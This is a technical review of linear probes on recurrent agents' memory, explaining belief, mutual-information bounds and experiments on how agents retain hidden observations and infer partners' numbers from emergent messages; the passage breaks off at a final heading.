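# Linear probes on a recurrent agent's memory: what they show about its own hidden observations and about other agents

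## Agents that must remember, and classifiers that read their memory

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether they can read a particular fact from it. The network stays fixed while the probe trains. This report covers probes on recurrent policies, which are networks that choose an agent's actions from its current input and a memory vector that they update at every time step. That vector is the hidden state, written h_t at time step t. Probing it can show what an agent has retained from earlier in an episode (one run of its task), including observations no longer in its input, and what it has learned about other agents.

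### Partial observability

Suppose an agent receives a number, 0, 1 or 2, at the first step of a ten-step episode. From the second step on, the part of the input that carried the number holds only zeros, and the input is called a masked observation. At the last step, the agent earns a reward if its action matches the number. The input at that step doesn't reveal the number, so an agent that reacts only to its current input can only guess and will be right a third of the time. An agent with a working memory can be right every time. This is an example of partial observability, which means that the current observation leaves out facts that matter for the task.

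A standard test of this kind is the T-Maze. The agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down beyond a crossroads at the far end of a corridor, and the agent can use that cue only after walking the whole corridor. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses corridors of length 50 and 100.

An agent may not need memory even when a fact is hidden, because the current observation may be enough to act well. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without memory in 37 scenarios from popular multi-agent benchmarks. All the learned policies depended on history to some extent, but only 43% needed memory to reach high returns. In the number game, masking prevents an agent from doing well with the current observation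 alone.

The task can be extended by adding a second agent with its own private number. The agents exchange one symbol per step, which arrives a step later, and each agent's reward depends on both numbers. Each agent observes its own number (its own state) directly, once, but has to infer the other's number (the partner state) from messages whose meaning the pair works out during training. Wu and Xiao (2026) built and probed a game of this type in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. The cooperative setting is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

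### History, belief and what a memory has to hold

Everything an agent has to go on at time t is its history, the sequence of observations o and actions a so far:

η_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The belief is the probability distribution over the hidden facts s given that history, b_t(s) = p(s | η_t). An ideal reasoner would update it after each action and new observation by Bayes' rule:

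b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ O(o_{t+1} | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) b_t(s)

Here T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ after the action, and O is the probability of the new observation if the world is in s′. The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ before the new observation is taken into account, and the factor in front reweights that prediction by how well s′ fits the observation.

In the number game, the agent's belief about its own number starts at one third for each value. If the agent sees a 2, the belief puts all its weight on 2 and stays there, because the number never changes and the later zeros are equally likely whatever it was. The correct belief about the partner's number depends on which symbols the partner sends for which numbers. If the partner sends one symbol for 0 and another for 1 or 2, an agent that receives the second symbol should give 1 and 2 a probability of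 one half each, and further copies of that symbol add no information. If the partner has a separate symbol for each number, the first message identifies the number. This dependence on the partner's behavior is why Tessera and colleagues describe the belief in a Dec-POMDP as covering the other agents' policies or histories as well as the state of the world, and why computing it exactly is usually infeasible.

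A recurrent policy has to summarize its history, because the history grows with every step while the hidden state stays the same size. A summary is a sufficient statistic for control if an agent acting on it can do as well as one acting on the full history. The belief is one such statistic. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, trace this result to Åström's 1965 work and describe the idea that a hidden state approximates the belief as the standard reading of recurrent policies.

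The belief can contain more than the agent needs. If the reward in the number game depended only on whether the number was odd, an agent could play perfectly without remembering the difference between 0 and 2. Leeftink and colleagues argue more generally that in continuous control problems such as robot locomotion, the hidden state need only carry the part of the belief that the best action depends on. They identify this part with the gradient of the value function, which is how the best achievable future cost changes as the state changes. They argue that this information would suffice, but when they trained policies on reward alone, most hidden states did not encode the gradient beyond what a linear readout could already get from the state of the environment.

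There is better evidence that training favours useful information. Lambrechts and colleagues added state variables to their environments that drifted at random and had no bearing on reward, then measured how much information a recurrent network's hidden states carried about each kind of variable. Over training, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell, though not to zero. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. So an agent's memory may contain information that serves no purpose, and an agent may play perfectly with part of the belief missing from its memory. The training objective also matters. These networks learned to predict the value of each action, which, as Lambrechts and colleagues note, generally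 requires a richer summary than choosing the best action does.

### The gated recurrent unit

A common design for the memory is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced. At each step it computes a proposed new memory, the candidate state h̃_t, and blends it with the old one. In the notation of Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, with input x_t:

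z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1})

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1})

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}))

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

W and U are learned weight matrices, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For each unit of the memory, the update gate z_t sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces. The reset gate r_t sets how much the old memory contributes to the candidate.

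Under this convention, an update gate near 0 keeps the old content and a gate near 1 overwrites it. Cho and colleagues used the opposite convention, in which z_t multiplies the old state, and both are in use.

The last equation shows how a GRU can keep a number it received only once. If a unit's update gate stays at 0.01, the unit's first value still has a weight of 0.99⁹, about 91%, after nine further updates. With the gate at 0.5, the weight is about 0.2%. Even then the information may survive, because the candidate also depends on the old memory and can write the same information back, possibly in another form, so we can't tell from the gates alone what a GRU has kept.

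Gating is not strictly necessary for this job. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a purely linear memory can track the belief exactly when the hidden state of the world changes deterministically. A private number that never changes is the simplest such case, and the reason is easy to see there. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

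log b_{t+1}(s) = log b_t(s) + log O(o_{t+1} | s) + constant

so the memory only has to keep a running total for each possible value of s. (An observation that rules a value out completely would send its total to minus infinity; a network can make do with a large negative number.) To turn the totals back into probabilities, one exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. That operation is the softmax, and it is also the last step of a linear probe. A belief about a fixed fact can thus sit in memory in a form that a linear probe would read perfectly. Whether a trained GRU stores it that way is an empirical matter.

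### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the trained agent, runs it for many episodes, and records pairs of a hidden state and a label, for instance h_5 and the private number in that episode. A linear probe is then a softmax classifier on h_t:

q(k | h_t) = exp(w_k · h_t + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t + b_j)

Each possible label k has one weight vector w_k and one offset b_k (a single number, unrelated to the belief). Training adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the correct label. The researcher then measures accuracy on episodes not used in training. For three labels and a hidden state of 128 units, the probe has 387 adjustable numbers. That is small for a neural network but enough to memorise some patterns, so careful studies add control tasks with randomly assigned labels.

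Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe this frozen-network, single-layer set-up as the usual one. The set-up is appealing because the probe does little computation of its own. It can only take weighted sums of the hidden state's units.

### What an accuracy figure says about information

The quantity behind talk of "information in the hidden state" is mutual information. Write H(S) for the entropy of the label S, the average uncertainty about it in bits, which is −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A number drawn evenly from three values has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Write H(S | h_t) for the uncertainty that remains once one knows the hidden state. Then

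I(S; h_t) = H(S) − H(S | h_t)

It is zero when the hidden state reveals nothing about the label, and 1.58 bits when it settles the number completely.

Nobody can compute this directly for a trained network, since the true distribution of hidden states is unknown. A probe's accuracy still puts a floor under it, by two steps that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out. First, the probe computes its guess Ŝ from h_t alone, and processing cannot create information, so I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; h_t). Second, a guess that is usually right leaves little uncertainty. To learn S from the guess, one can first ask whether the guess is correct. With an error rate ε, the answer is worth at most H₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. Only in the fraction ε of cases where the guess is wrong does one have to pick among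 the other M − 1 labels. Together, these steps give Fano's bound:

I(S; h_t) ≥ H(S) − H₂(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

For three equally likely labels the guarantee works out as follows.

| Accuracy on new episodes | Information guaranteed, out of 1.58 bits |
|---|---|
| 33.3% (chance) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 1.02 |
| 99% | 1.49 |
| 100% | 1.58 |

The bound guarantees much less information than the accuracy suggests. This is also true for two equally likely labels, where 99% accuracy corresponds to only 0.92 bits out of 1, according to *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020). The bound also prevents a common misreading of high accuracy. If one of two labels occurs 90% of the time, a probe that always names it scores 90%, and the formula correctly returns zero.

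The formula requires the probe's true error rate, so accuracy on its training data can't be used, and a small test set leaves the bound uncertain. The result is also only a lower bound, and *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that it may be a vast underestimate. It is exact only in a special case identified by Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, where the probe is wrong equally often whichever label it predicts and all the wrong labels are equally likely.

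The cross-entropy usually gives a better lower bound because it reflects how confident the probe was. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the mutual information is at least H(S) minus the probe's cross-entropy, and that the gap between the two measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Since a better probe gives a tighter bound, they conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, however complex.

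### Present, readable, used

That advice fits only one of three questions about a hidden state. The first is whether the information is present, in the sense of mutual information. Taken strictly, this condition is almost too easy to meet. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a language model that gives every sentence its own vectors has lost no information about the sentence. Much the same is true of a GRU in a game with finitely many histories. Barring coincidences and rounding, different histories produce slightly different hidden states, so some information about the number remains even in a network that has almost erased it. The hidden state also cannot hold more information about the partner's number than the agent's history, including messages, has provided.

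Information can be present in an agent's memory without being linearly readable. Suppose two memory units are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they agree. Together the units determine the label completely, which is one full bit of information, but no linear rule gets more than three of the four combinations right. Choi and colleagues found a milder form of this in a speech-recognition network. Information about the input can only shrink from layer to layer, but a linear probe's estimate of it peaked in the middle layers, where the information was easier to separate. An agent may therefore still remember a fact even if a linear probe fails to find it. If the probe succeeds, the fact is available in a simple form, which is more useful to know than that it is present.

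Neither result shows that the policy uses the information, in the sense that changing or removing it in the hidden state would change what the agent does. Karim and colleagues found readable information going unused in language models, though not in recurrent agents. Their prompts assigned values to two keys, with filler text after each, and then asked for the first value. On trials with 256 tokens of filler where a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, named a wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. They measure this gap by dividing the information that the output carries about the correct value by the information that the internal state carries. A low ratio proves that the model left some readable information unused. A high ratio is weaker evidence that the policy uses what a particular probe reads, because the policy may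 get the same fact from a different part of the hidden state. Only an intervention on the hidden state can distinguish these two possibilities.

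## Does the agent keep what it can no longer see?

In Wu and Xiao's version of the two-agent number game, each agent sees its own number only at step 0 of ten, during training as well as testing. A second number, the context, stays in view throughout, as does the step number t. The context is unrelated to the private number and takes one of six values in training. At every step the agent sends a symbol and takes two actions, one about itself and one about its partner. The correct self-action is

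a = (own state + context + t) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. With an own state of 2 and a context of 4, the correct self-action at step 5 is 11 mod 3, which is 2. The other action follows the same formula with the partner's number in place of the agent's own. An agent that forgets its number therefore starts losing reward at once.

Each agent is a GRU with 128 memory units. Three linear layers, called heads, read h_t and produce the symbol and the two actions.

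### A perfect score at every step

Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from scratch, each in an independent run, or seed. They then fitted linear probes to the hidden states at each step. The probe for the agent's own state had an accuracy of 1.000 at every step from 0 to 9 in all ten seeds. Step 0 doesn't test memory, because the number is still in the input, but steps 1 to 9 do.

In the main training condition, each agent also received an echo, a copy of its own previous message that the environment replaced with a random symbol a quarter of the time. An agent's messages depend on its number, so the echo could have carried information about the number back to the agent. Wu and Xiao therefore trained ten more pairs without the echo, and the own-state probe again scored 1.000 at every step.

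The agent could otherwise get the number only from its partner's messages, which is unlikely. The partner would have to learn the number and then use symbols to send it back to an agent that already had it. Wu and Xiao found that messages carry far more information about the sender's number than about the receiver's. When they silenced all incoming messages in the echo-trained agents, self-action accuracy stayed at 97.5%. The number almost certainly stays in the recurrent memory.

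Different networks store the number in memory in different forms. When Wu and Xiao moved an own-state probe between agents trained with the echo and agents trained without it, its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.38, close to the one third expected from guessing. Both kinds of agent retain the number perfectly, but a probe has to be trained separately for each network.

### How a GRU holds a value for nine steps

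A memory unit can keep a value by letting it fade slowly. Suppose the unit starts at −1, 0 or +1 for the three possible numbers, and each step multiplies it by a retention factor, which is one minus the update gate in the GRU equations. The table shows what is left of the starting value after nine steps and how well the best possible decoder could recover the number from that unit alone.

| Retention factor per step | Size left after nine steps | Accuracy with no disturbance | Accuracy with random disturbance (standard deviation 0.1) |
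|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 100% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 100% | over 99.99% |

If nothing else disturbs the unit, the size of the trace doesn't matter. A computer stores 0.002 with about the same relative precision as 1, and a probe can make up for the shrinkage with larger weights. Once something else moves the unit by about 0.1, a probe can still use a trace of 0.39 but not one of 0.002.

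A trained GRU contains no random noise of this kind. The disturbance comes from the context, the step number and the messages, which all affect the same units. A linear probe can cancel some of it by subtracting other units that respond to the same inputs, and with 128 units, it has many to choose from. The score depends on how large the trace is compared with the variation the probe cannot cancel. A perfect score can therefore come from a strong memory of the number or a very faint one.

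A GRU can also rebuild a value instead of letting it fade. If a unit's update gate is fully open, the candidate replaces the old value, h, at every step. If the candidate is tanh(2h), a starting value of 0.5 becomes 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles near 0.96, while a starting value of −0.5 settles near −0.96. After a small disturbance, the unit returns to the nearer of these two resting values. One such unit can therefore hold the answer to a yes-or-no question indefinitely, and two can hold a whole number from 0 to 2. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which of these mechanisms a trained agent uses.

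### What good play already implies

We could have predicted most of the own-state result from the agents' scores. The self-action head is itself a linear readout of h_t, and it is right 97.5% of the time. Anyone who knows the context and the step can undo the sum:

own state = (self-action − context − t) mod 3

The self-action therefore provides a guess at the own state that is also right 97.5% of the time. With an error rate of 0.025 and three equally likely labels, Fano's bound gives

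1.585 − H₂(0.025) − 0.025 · log₂ 2 = 1.585 − 0.169 − 0.025 ≈ 1.39 bits

So at least 1.39 of the 1.585 bits of own state have to be in h_t, before anyone trains a probe. (This applies to the contexts used in training, since on new ones the self-action is right only about a third of the time.)

Strictly, the bound applies to the information in h_t, the context and the step together, so an agent could play the self-action perfectly without storing its number directly. It could add the number to the context at step 0 and keep only the sum modulo 3. Anyone who knew the context could recover the number from that sum, but a linear probe on h_t might fail, because undoing addition modulo 3 is not a linear operation.

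The probe's result makes this possibility very unlikely. For any one context and step, the self-action head is already a linear probe for the agent's own state, once we relabel its outputs. If the agent plays well, a linear readout must therefore exist for each context separately. The trained probe shows that a single readout works for all six contexts, so this state is available in a form that does not depend on the context.

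The probe also gives a figure for each step, whereas the 97.5% accuracy of the self-actions is an average over ten steps. If all the errors fell on one step, a quarter of the self-actions at that step would be wrong, and Fano's bound for it would drop to 0.52 bits. The probe makes almost no errors, so forgetting can't explain the 2.5% of self-actions that are wrong. Those errors must arise after the memory, either in the arithmetic or, if the policy samples its actions, in the random draw.

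Wu and Xiao count retention among the "expected outcomes that validate the approach rather than surprising discoveries". They reason that the agent sees the number once, needs it at every step, and can keep it only in its recurrent memory. They use the result as groundwork for their main experiment, on how agents react when the echo does not match the message they meant to send. That reading seems right. The score doesn't even establish that training was needed, since an untrained GRU may also carry a trace of its first input.

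### Memory that develops during training

Lambrechts and colleagues studied cases where retention was far from guaranteed. As they trained their networks to predict the future reward from each action, they periodically estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief.

They compared five kinds of recurrent cell. These were the GRU, the long short-term memory or LSTM (an older gated design), a simplified gated unit, and two "bistable" cells, which can settle at one of two resting values much as the tanh(2h) unit does. The tasks were:

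- the T-Maze with a corridor of 50 or 100 steps;
- a T-Maze of length 50 in which 30% of moves go in a random direction;
- the Mountain Hike, where the agent walks towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude;
- a harder Mountain Hike that also hides which of four directions the agent faces.

Their estimator, called MINE, is a second neural network that gives a score T to a pair consisting of a hidden state and a belief. Training raises the quantity

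(average of T over true pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

where a shuffled pair combines a hidden state from one moment with a belief from another. With the best possible scoring function this quantity equals the mutual information, and with any other it is lower. The scoring network can be highly nonlinear, so MINE measures whether the information is present and not whether a linear probe could read it.

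In the T-Maze of length 50, the agent can be in 102 different states before the episode ends, so a complete belief contains log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information. The best policies reached an estimated 6.5 bits. At length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

Most of those bits describe the agent's position rather than the cue. The 102 states are 51 positions in each of two mazes, so position accounts for up to 5.67 bits and the cue for exactly one. An estimate of 6.5 bits therefore implies that the hidden state holds at least 0.83 bits about the cue. At length 100, position can account for up to 6.66 bits, and this lower bound falls to about 0.34 bits. Here too behaviour is the stronger evidence, because an agent that always takes the correct turn at the crossroads must have kept the whole bit.

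Lambrechts and colleagues also found that no network with less than 5 bits of information earned the maximum return in either of these mazes, and they conclude that a good policy requires a minimum amount of information. But a single remembered bit is enough to act perfectly, because an agent can see when it is in the corridor and when it is at the crossroads. The networks probably store more because of how they were trained. They learn to predict a reward that depends on how far away the treasure is, so they have to track the agent's position.

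Information and return rose together. Across all cells and stages of training, their linear correlation was 0.82 in the T-Maze of length 50 and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four tasks. Some correlation is expected between any two quantities that increase during training, so the differences between cells are more informative. The LSTM had low return and low information in the T-Mazes. At length 100 the GRU also had trouble, and its information grew more slowly than that of the remaining cells.

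The networks tended to gain information about relevant variables and lose it about irrelevant ones, but this is evidently something a network has to learn, and some don't. When Lambrechts and colleagues added a single irrelevant variable to the T-Maze, one of the bistable cells did not lose information about it. With four such variables, this cell also failed to gain information about the relevant ones, and its return stayed low. The GRU did gain relevant information and lose irrelevant information, and it continued to do so long after its policy had become optimal.

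### Interruption and overwriting

All these measurements depend on which histories the agent experiences. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by making a GRU agent act partly or wholly at random while they measured its memory. Information about the belief still increased over training, but the hidden state held less of it when the agent acted more randomly.

A practical version of the problem arises when something else takes over an agent's controls. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone that flies to a destination through moving traffic. A supervisor, which could represent a human pilot or a collision-avoidance system, sometimes overrides the drone's policy and later hands control back. The hidden state keeps updating during the override, but on observations that result from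 the supervisor's manoeuvres.

After such interruptions, task variables were harder to decode from the hidden state and collisions were more likely. Conrad and colleagues then built three architectures that take the interruption into account, for instance by giving it its own memory. All three preserved more decodable information than the standard policy. The best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without performing worse in uninterrupted flights.

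When decodability falls, the network may have lost the information, or it may still hold it in a form that the old probe cannot read, as when Wu and Xiao moved a probe from one set of agents to another. Fitting a new probe to the hidden states after the interruption helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe succeeds, the information was only re-encoded. The agent may still be unable to use it in flight, because the policy's output layer is also a fixed readout and may have the same difficulty as the old probe.

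When a value can change, an agent's memory has to replace it as well as keep it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors in which each new corridor begins with a cue that cancels the last one. Each corridor after the first therefore requires the agent to overwrite the old cue, while a maze with only one corridor tests retention alone.

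The experiment compared an LSTM with three newer designs: a transformer with a cache of past states, the Stable Hadamard Memory, and the Fast and Forgetful Memory, which stores the past as traces that decay exponentially. Each figure below is the share of episodes the agents completed in corridors of random length up to 10 steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Corridors in the chain | LSTM | Transformer | Stable Hadamard | Fast and Forgetful |
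|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Fast and Forgetful Memory retained one cue perfectly but failed completely with three. It did far better when all corridors had the same length, completing every chain of ten five-step corridors. Its fixed decay schedule seems to suit cues that arrive at regular intervals. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has an advantage because it can open its forget gate when a new cue appears. In a further comparison, a GRU handled changes in corridor length less well than the LSTM, and a recurrent network without gates did worse than both.

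These success rates don't measure memory. An agent that fails may have lost the new cue, or it may hold both cues and follow the wrong one, and only examining its hidden state could show which. The ranking also depends on the task. In the simplest version of a second environment, where an agent has to remember the colour of one cube, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, while the three newer designs succeeded every time. In the harder versions, where agents had to track several cubes that jumped to new places, every design scored zero.

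### A constant number, hidden all at once

The masking in Wu and Xiao's game is an extreme case. The number is certain from the start and never changes, so the ideal memory keeps it unaltered.

If the number faded gradually, for instance because the sensor became less reliable at each step, the agent would have to combine several uncertain readings and give the earlier ones more weight. That is closer to the Mountain Hike with a hidden orientation, where the agent never observes the direction it faces and has to infer it from how its altitude changes as it moves. An agent's ability to store a value it knows with certainty is little evidence that it can make this kind of inference.

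Suppose instead that the number can change, and that at each step it switches to one of the other two values with a total probability of 10%. The ideal belief then drifts back towards one third for each value, and its distance from one third is multiplied by 0.85 at each step. After nine steps the original number is still the best guess, but it is right only 49% of the time. A probe for the current number could not exceed 49%, even if the agent remembered the original perfectly, so a fall in probe accuracy does not show that the agent has forgotten. The probe should be compared with the ideal belief, because a good memory would also move its confidence in the old value towards one third at that rate.

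Wu and Xiao also trained five pairs on a version of their game in which one agent's number changed in 40% of episodes, at step 2 or 3. The agent saw its new number only once, when it changed. On a channel without errors, the change raised the probability that the agent would send a message at that step by 0.52, and within two steps the partner was acting on the new number in 93% of cases. But the agent chooses that message while the new number is still in its input, so the message alone can't show that the new number has replaced the old one in memory.

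Wu and Xiao also point out that this version does not test whether the agent would keep the number through a stretch in which it had no use for it. In both versions the self-action needs the number at every step, so training constantly rewards keeping it. The T-Maze does contain such a stretch, because the cue affects neither the best action nor the reward it will bring until the agent reaches the crossroads. The GRU struggled to reach the maximum return in the longer of these mazes, with 100 steps to cross.

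## How partner information enters through messages

In the two-agent number game, an agent can get information about its partner's number only during the episode. To find out when this happens, Wu and Xiao fitted a linear probe at each step to predict the partner's number from the agent's hidden state, while the agents exchanged messages as usual.

The probe was right 33.4% of the time at step 0, which is what guessing gives, and 99.9% of the time by step 2. Accuracy rose similarly for agents trained without the echo, from 33.6% to 100%.

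This timing fits the one-step delay on messages, since the hidden state at step 0 comes before any message and the hidden state at step 2 comes after two messages.

With an error rate of 0.001, Fano's bound implies that the hidden state contains at least 1.57 of the 1.585 bits of the partner's number, so the first two messages together must carry almost all of it. A single message could do so, because it is one of seven symbols (six tokens and a silence symbol) and can carry up to 2.81 bits. Each agent only needs to send its own number, though Wu and Xiao call the channel narrow because seven symbols are too few to name all nine combinations of the two numbers. They estimate that the average message carries about 0.14 bits, but that estimate seems to pool all ten steps, and many messages are silent because speaking slightly reduces the agents' reward.

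### Why the messages must be the source

An agent can get information about its partner's private number only through messages. The environment draws the agents' numbers and contexts independently, so an agent's own number and context give no clue to its partner's. The agents have separate networks whose weights are fixed during testing, so the weights can't contain a number that the environment has just drawn. The agents share a reward that depends on both numbers, but they don't receive it as an input.

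The probe's score at step 0, before any message arrives, is a check on this set-up. It would be above chance if the two numbers were correlated, or if a programming error put the partner's number into the agent's first input.

To test the rest of the episode, Wu and Xiao replaced all incoming messages with silence. The share of correct actions about the partner fell from 91.1% to 33.3%. The share of steps at which both agents got both of their actions right fell from 85.7% to 10.6%, about what two agents would achieve if each knew its own number and guessed the other's.

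Even a perfect pair could not reach 100% on the partner's number, because no message has arrived at step 0 and the agent has to guess. The ceiling over ten steps is

(1/3 + 9) / 10 ≈ 0.933

Messages therefore raise accuracy by 0.578 out of a possible 0.600. Over the nine steps after the first, the agents are right about the partner's number 97.5% of the time, the same accuracy as for their own number.

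Most of the remaining shortfall seems to occur at step 1. Wu and Xiao report that the trained partner's first symbol raises the receiver's probability of the correct number from 0.334 to 0.803. If the receiver acts correctly at that step with the same probability, the agents lose 0.20 correct actions per episode at step 1, out of a total loss of 0.23 relative to the ceiling. So in some pairs the first symbol doesn't fully identify the number. The penalty for speaking may be the reason. An agent could send a token at once if its number is 0, wait one step before sending it if the number is 1, and stay silent if the number is 2. With this scheme, its partner couldn't tell 1 from 2 until step 2.

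Silence can thus carry meaning in this game, which makes the test with silenced messages harder to interpret. An agent that receives only silence may be guessing at random, or it may be acting confidently on the number silence usually stands for. Its accuracy would be one third in both cases, since any guess unrelated to the partner's number is right a third of the time. The test shows that the agents need messages, but not what the hidden state contains without them.

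Wu and Xiao also replaced a received symbol with one that the same sender had sent in another episode. Two decisions later, if no newer message had arrived, the receiver's probability of acting correctly was 0.45 lower. By then the replacement had left the input, so it could affect the action only through the hidden state. If the receiver had relied on that symbol alone, the drop would have been about 0.67, because a replacement still indicates the right number about a third of the time. Earlier messages probably account for the difference.

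Training also determines which inputs affect the memory. In one control condition, each agent had a second input line with the same format as a message. This line carried one of the agent's own symbols from an unrelated episode, so it gave no information about the current one. The agents learned to ignore it. Changing the symbol on this line moved their hidden states by a distance of only 0.09, while changing the partner's symbol moved them by 3.19.

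### Codes that only the trained partner can read

The reward depends on whether the actions are right, not on which symbol stands for which number. There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to give three numbers different symbols, and apart from the penalty for speaking, they all work equally well. No two of Wu and Xiao's ten pairs learned the same code.

Wu and Xiao then combined senders and receivers from different pairs, which gave 90 combinations. The first symbol from a sender in another pair raised the receiver's probability of the correct number by only 0.001 on average, compared with 0.469 for the sender it had trained with. In 51 of the 90 combinations, the receiver did worse with communication than without it.

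Symbols can have an effect even when the average is near zero. Suppose all senders use the same three symbols but assign them to the numbers in a random order. A receiver that decodes them using one fixed order will get all three numbers right under one of the six possible orders, one right under three of them, and none right under the other two. Its average accuracy is one third, which is chance, but individual combinations of sender and receiver range from always right to always wrong. Wu and Xiao's combinations also varied, and those whose codes happened to match better at the first step gained more from communication over the whole episode, with a correlation of 0.71.

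A stranger's symbols still depend on the stranger's number, and different symbols affect the receiver's hidden states differently. A new probe fitted to these states might therefore recover the number even when the receiver acts on the wrong number. A probe fitted earlier, on the trained partner's messages, would probably make the same mistakes as the receiver.

An outsider can work out such a code by watching how the receiver responds. In Wu and Xiao's game, anyone who knows the receiver's context and the step can infer the partner's number from the receiver's action about its partner, just as they can infer the receiver's own number from its self-action. Repeating this over many episodes shows which symbols go with which numbers. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, study a harder case. A speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends one message to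 a listener, who walks to the goal. The outsider sees the message and the moves, but neither the goal nor the listener's starting point.

Cope and McBurney's outsider assumes that the listener takes a shortest path, so if the listener moves right twice and up once, the goal cannot be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. Each new episode with the same message can rule out more goal locations. Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make this kind of inference by having it propose a starting state, simulate the game from there, and adjust the proposal until the simulated moves matched the observed ones.

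On a grid of 25 squares, the network found the right goal for 12 of the 25 messages. It was one step off for another 12 and two steps off for the remaining one. The conditions were favourable, since every goal had its own message and the network could use the same policy that had produced the listener's moves. But the network never saw a true goal during training, whereas a linear probe on a hidden state is trained with the correct label for every example.

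### How evidence from several messages adds up

If one symbol identifies the partner's number, the agent only has to store that number, as it stores its own. When messages are unreliable, the agent also has to combine several of them. Wu and Xiao trained their agents on a channel that replaced a quarter of messages with a random one of the seven symbols. Communication then raised partner-action accuracy by 0.542, compared with 0.578 without the random replacements.

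In an idealised version, the sender has one symbol for each number and repeats it at every step, and the channel corrupts each message independently. The correct symbol arrives with probability 0.75 + 0.25/7 = 22/28, and each other symbol arrives with probability 1/28. A symbol is therefore 22 times as likely to arrive when the sender has the number it stands for as when the sender has either of the other two. If a receiver starts with equal belief in all three numbers, its belief in the number indicated by the first message is 22/(22 + 1 + 1), or 0.917. After a second message that agrees, that belief rises to 22²/(22² + 1 + 1), or 0.996.

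| Numbers that the symbols stand for | Belief in 0 | Belief in 1 | Belief in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message yet | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0, 0 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0, 1 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.022 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.955 | 0.043 | 0.002 |

The four symbols that stand for no number are equally likely whatever the number is, so they leave the belief unchanged.

In logarithms, each symbol adds log 22, or 3.09, to the running total for its number. The memory then only has to count how often each of the three symbols has arrived, and the belief is

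b = softmax(3.09 n₀, 3.09 n₁, 3.09 n₂)

where n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the counts. This has the form of a linear probe with a weight of 3.09 on each count. A linear readout can therefore give the exact belief even when the messages conflict.

The probe's 99.9% accuracy doesn't show that trained agents combine messages in this way. With a quarter of messages replaced, the first two are both random in one episode out of sixteen, and the agent can then only guess, so no probe could exceed 1 − (1/16)(2/3), or 95.8%, at step 2. Wu and Xiao must therefore have recorded this probe's hidden states with uncorrupted messages, and on a clean channel the agents may have nothing to combine.

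A different experiment comes closer to testing this. Wu and Xiao forced a wrong symbol onto an otherwise clean channel. They then measured how much the sender's next message improved the receiver's later accuracy compared with silence, and subtracted the improvement that the same message gives when there has been no error. This extra gain was 0.196 after an error at step 1, 0.075 after an error at step 2, and 0.012 after an error at step 3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

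The idealised receiver shows a similar decline. A correction raises its belief in the right number from 0.489 to 0.955 if it had one correct symbol before the error, but only from 0.955 to 0.998 if it had two. This resemblance is weak evidence, however, because the senders also became less likely to send a message after later errors, and a correction can't help the receiver if it isn't sent.

### When a linear memory is enough

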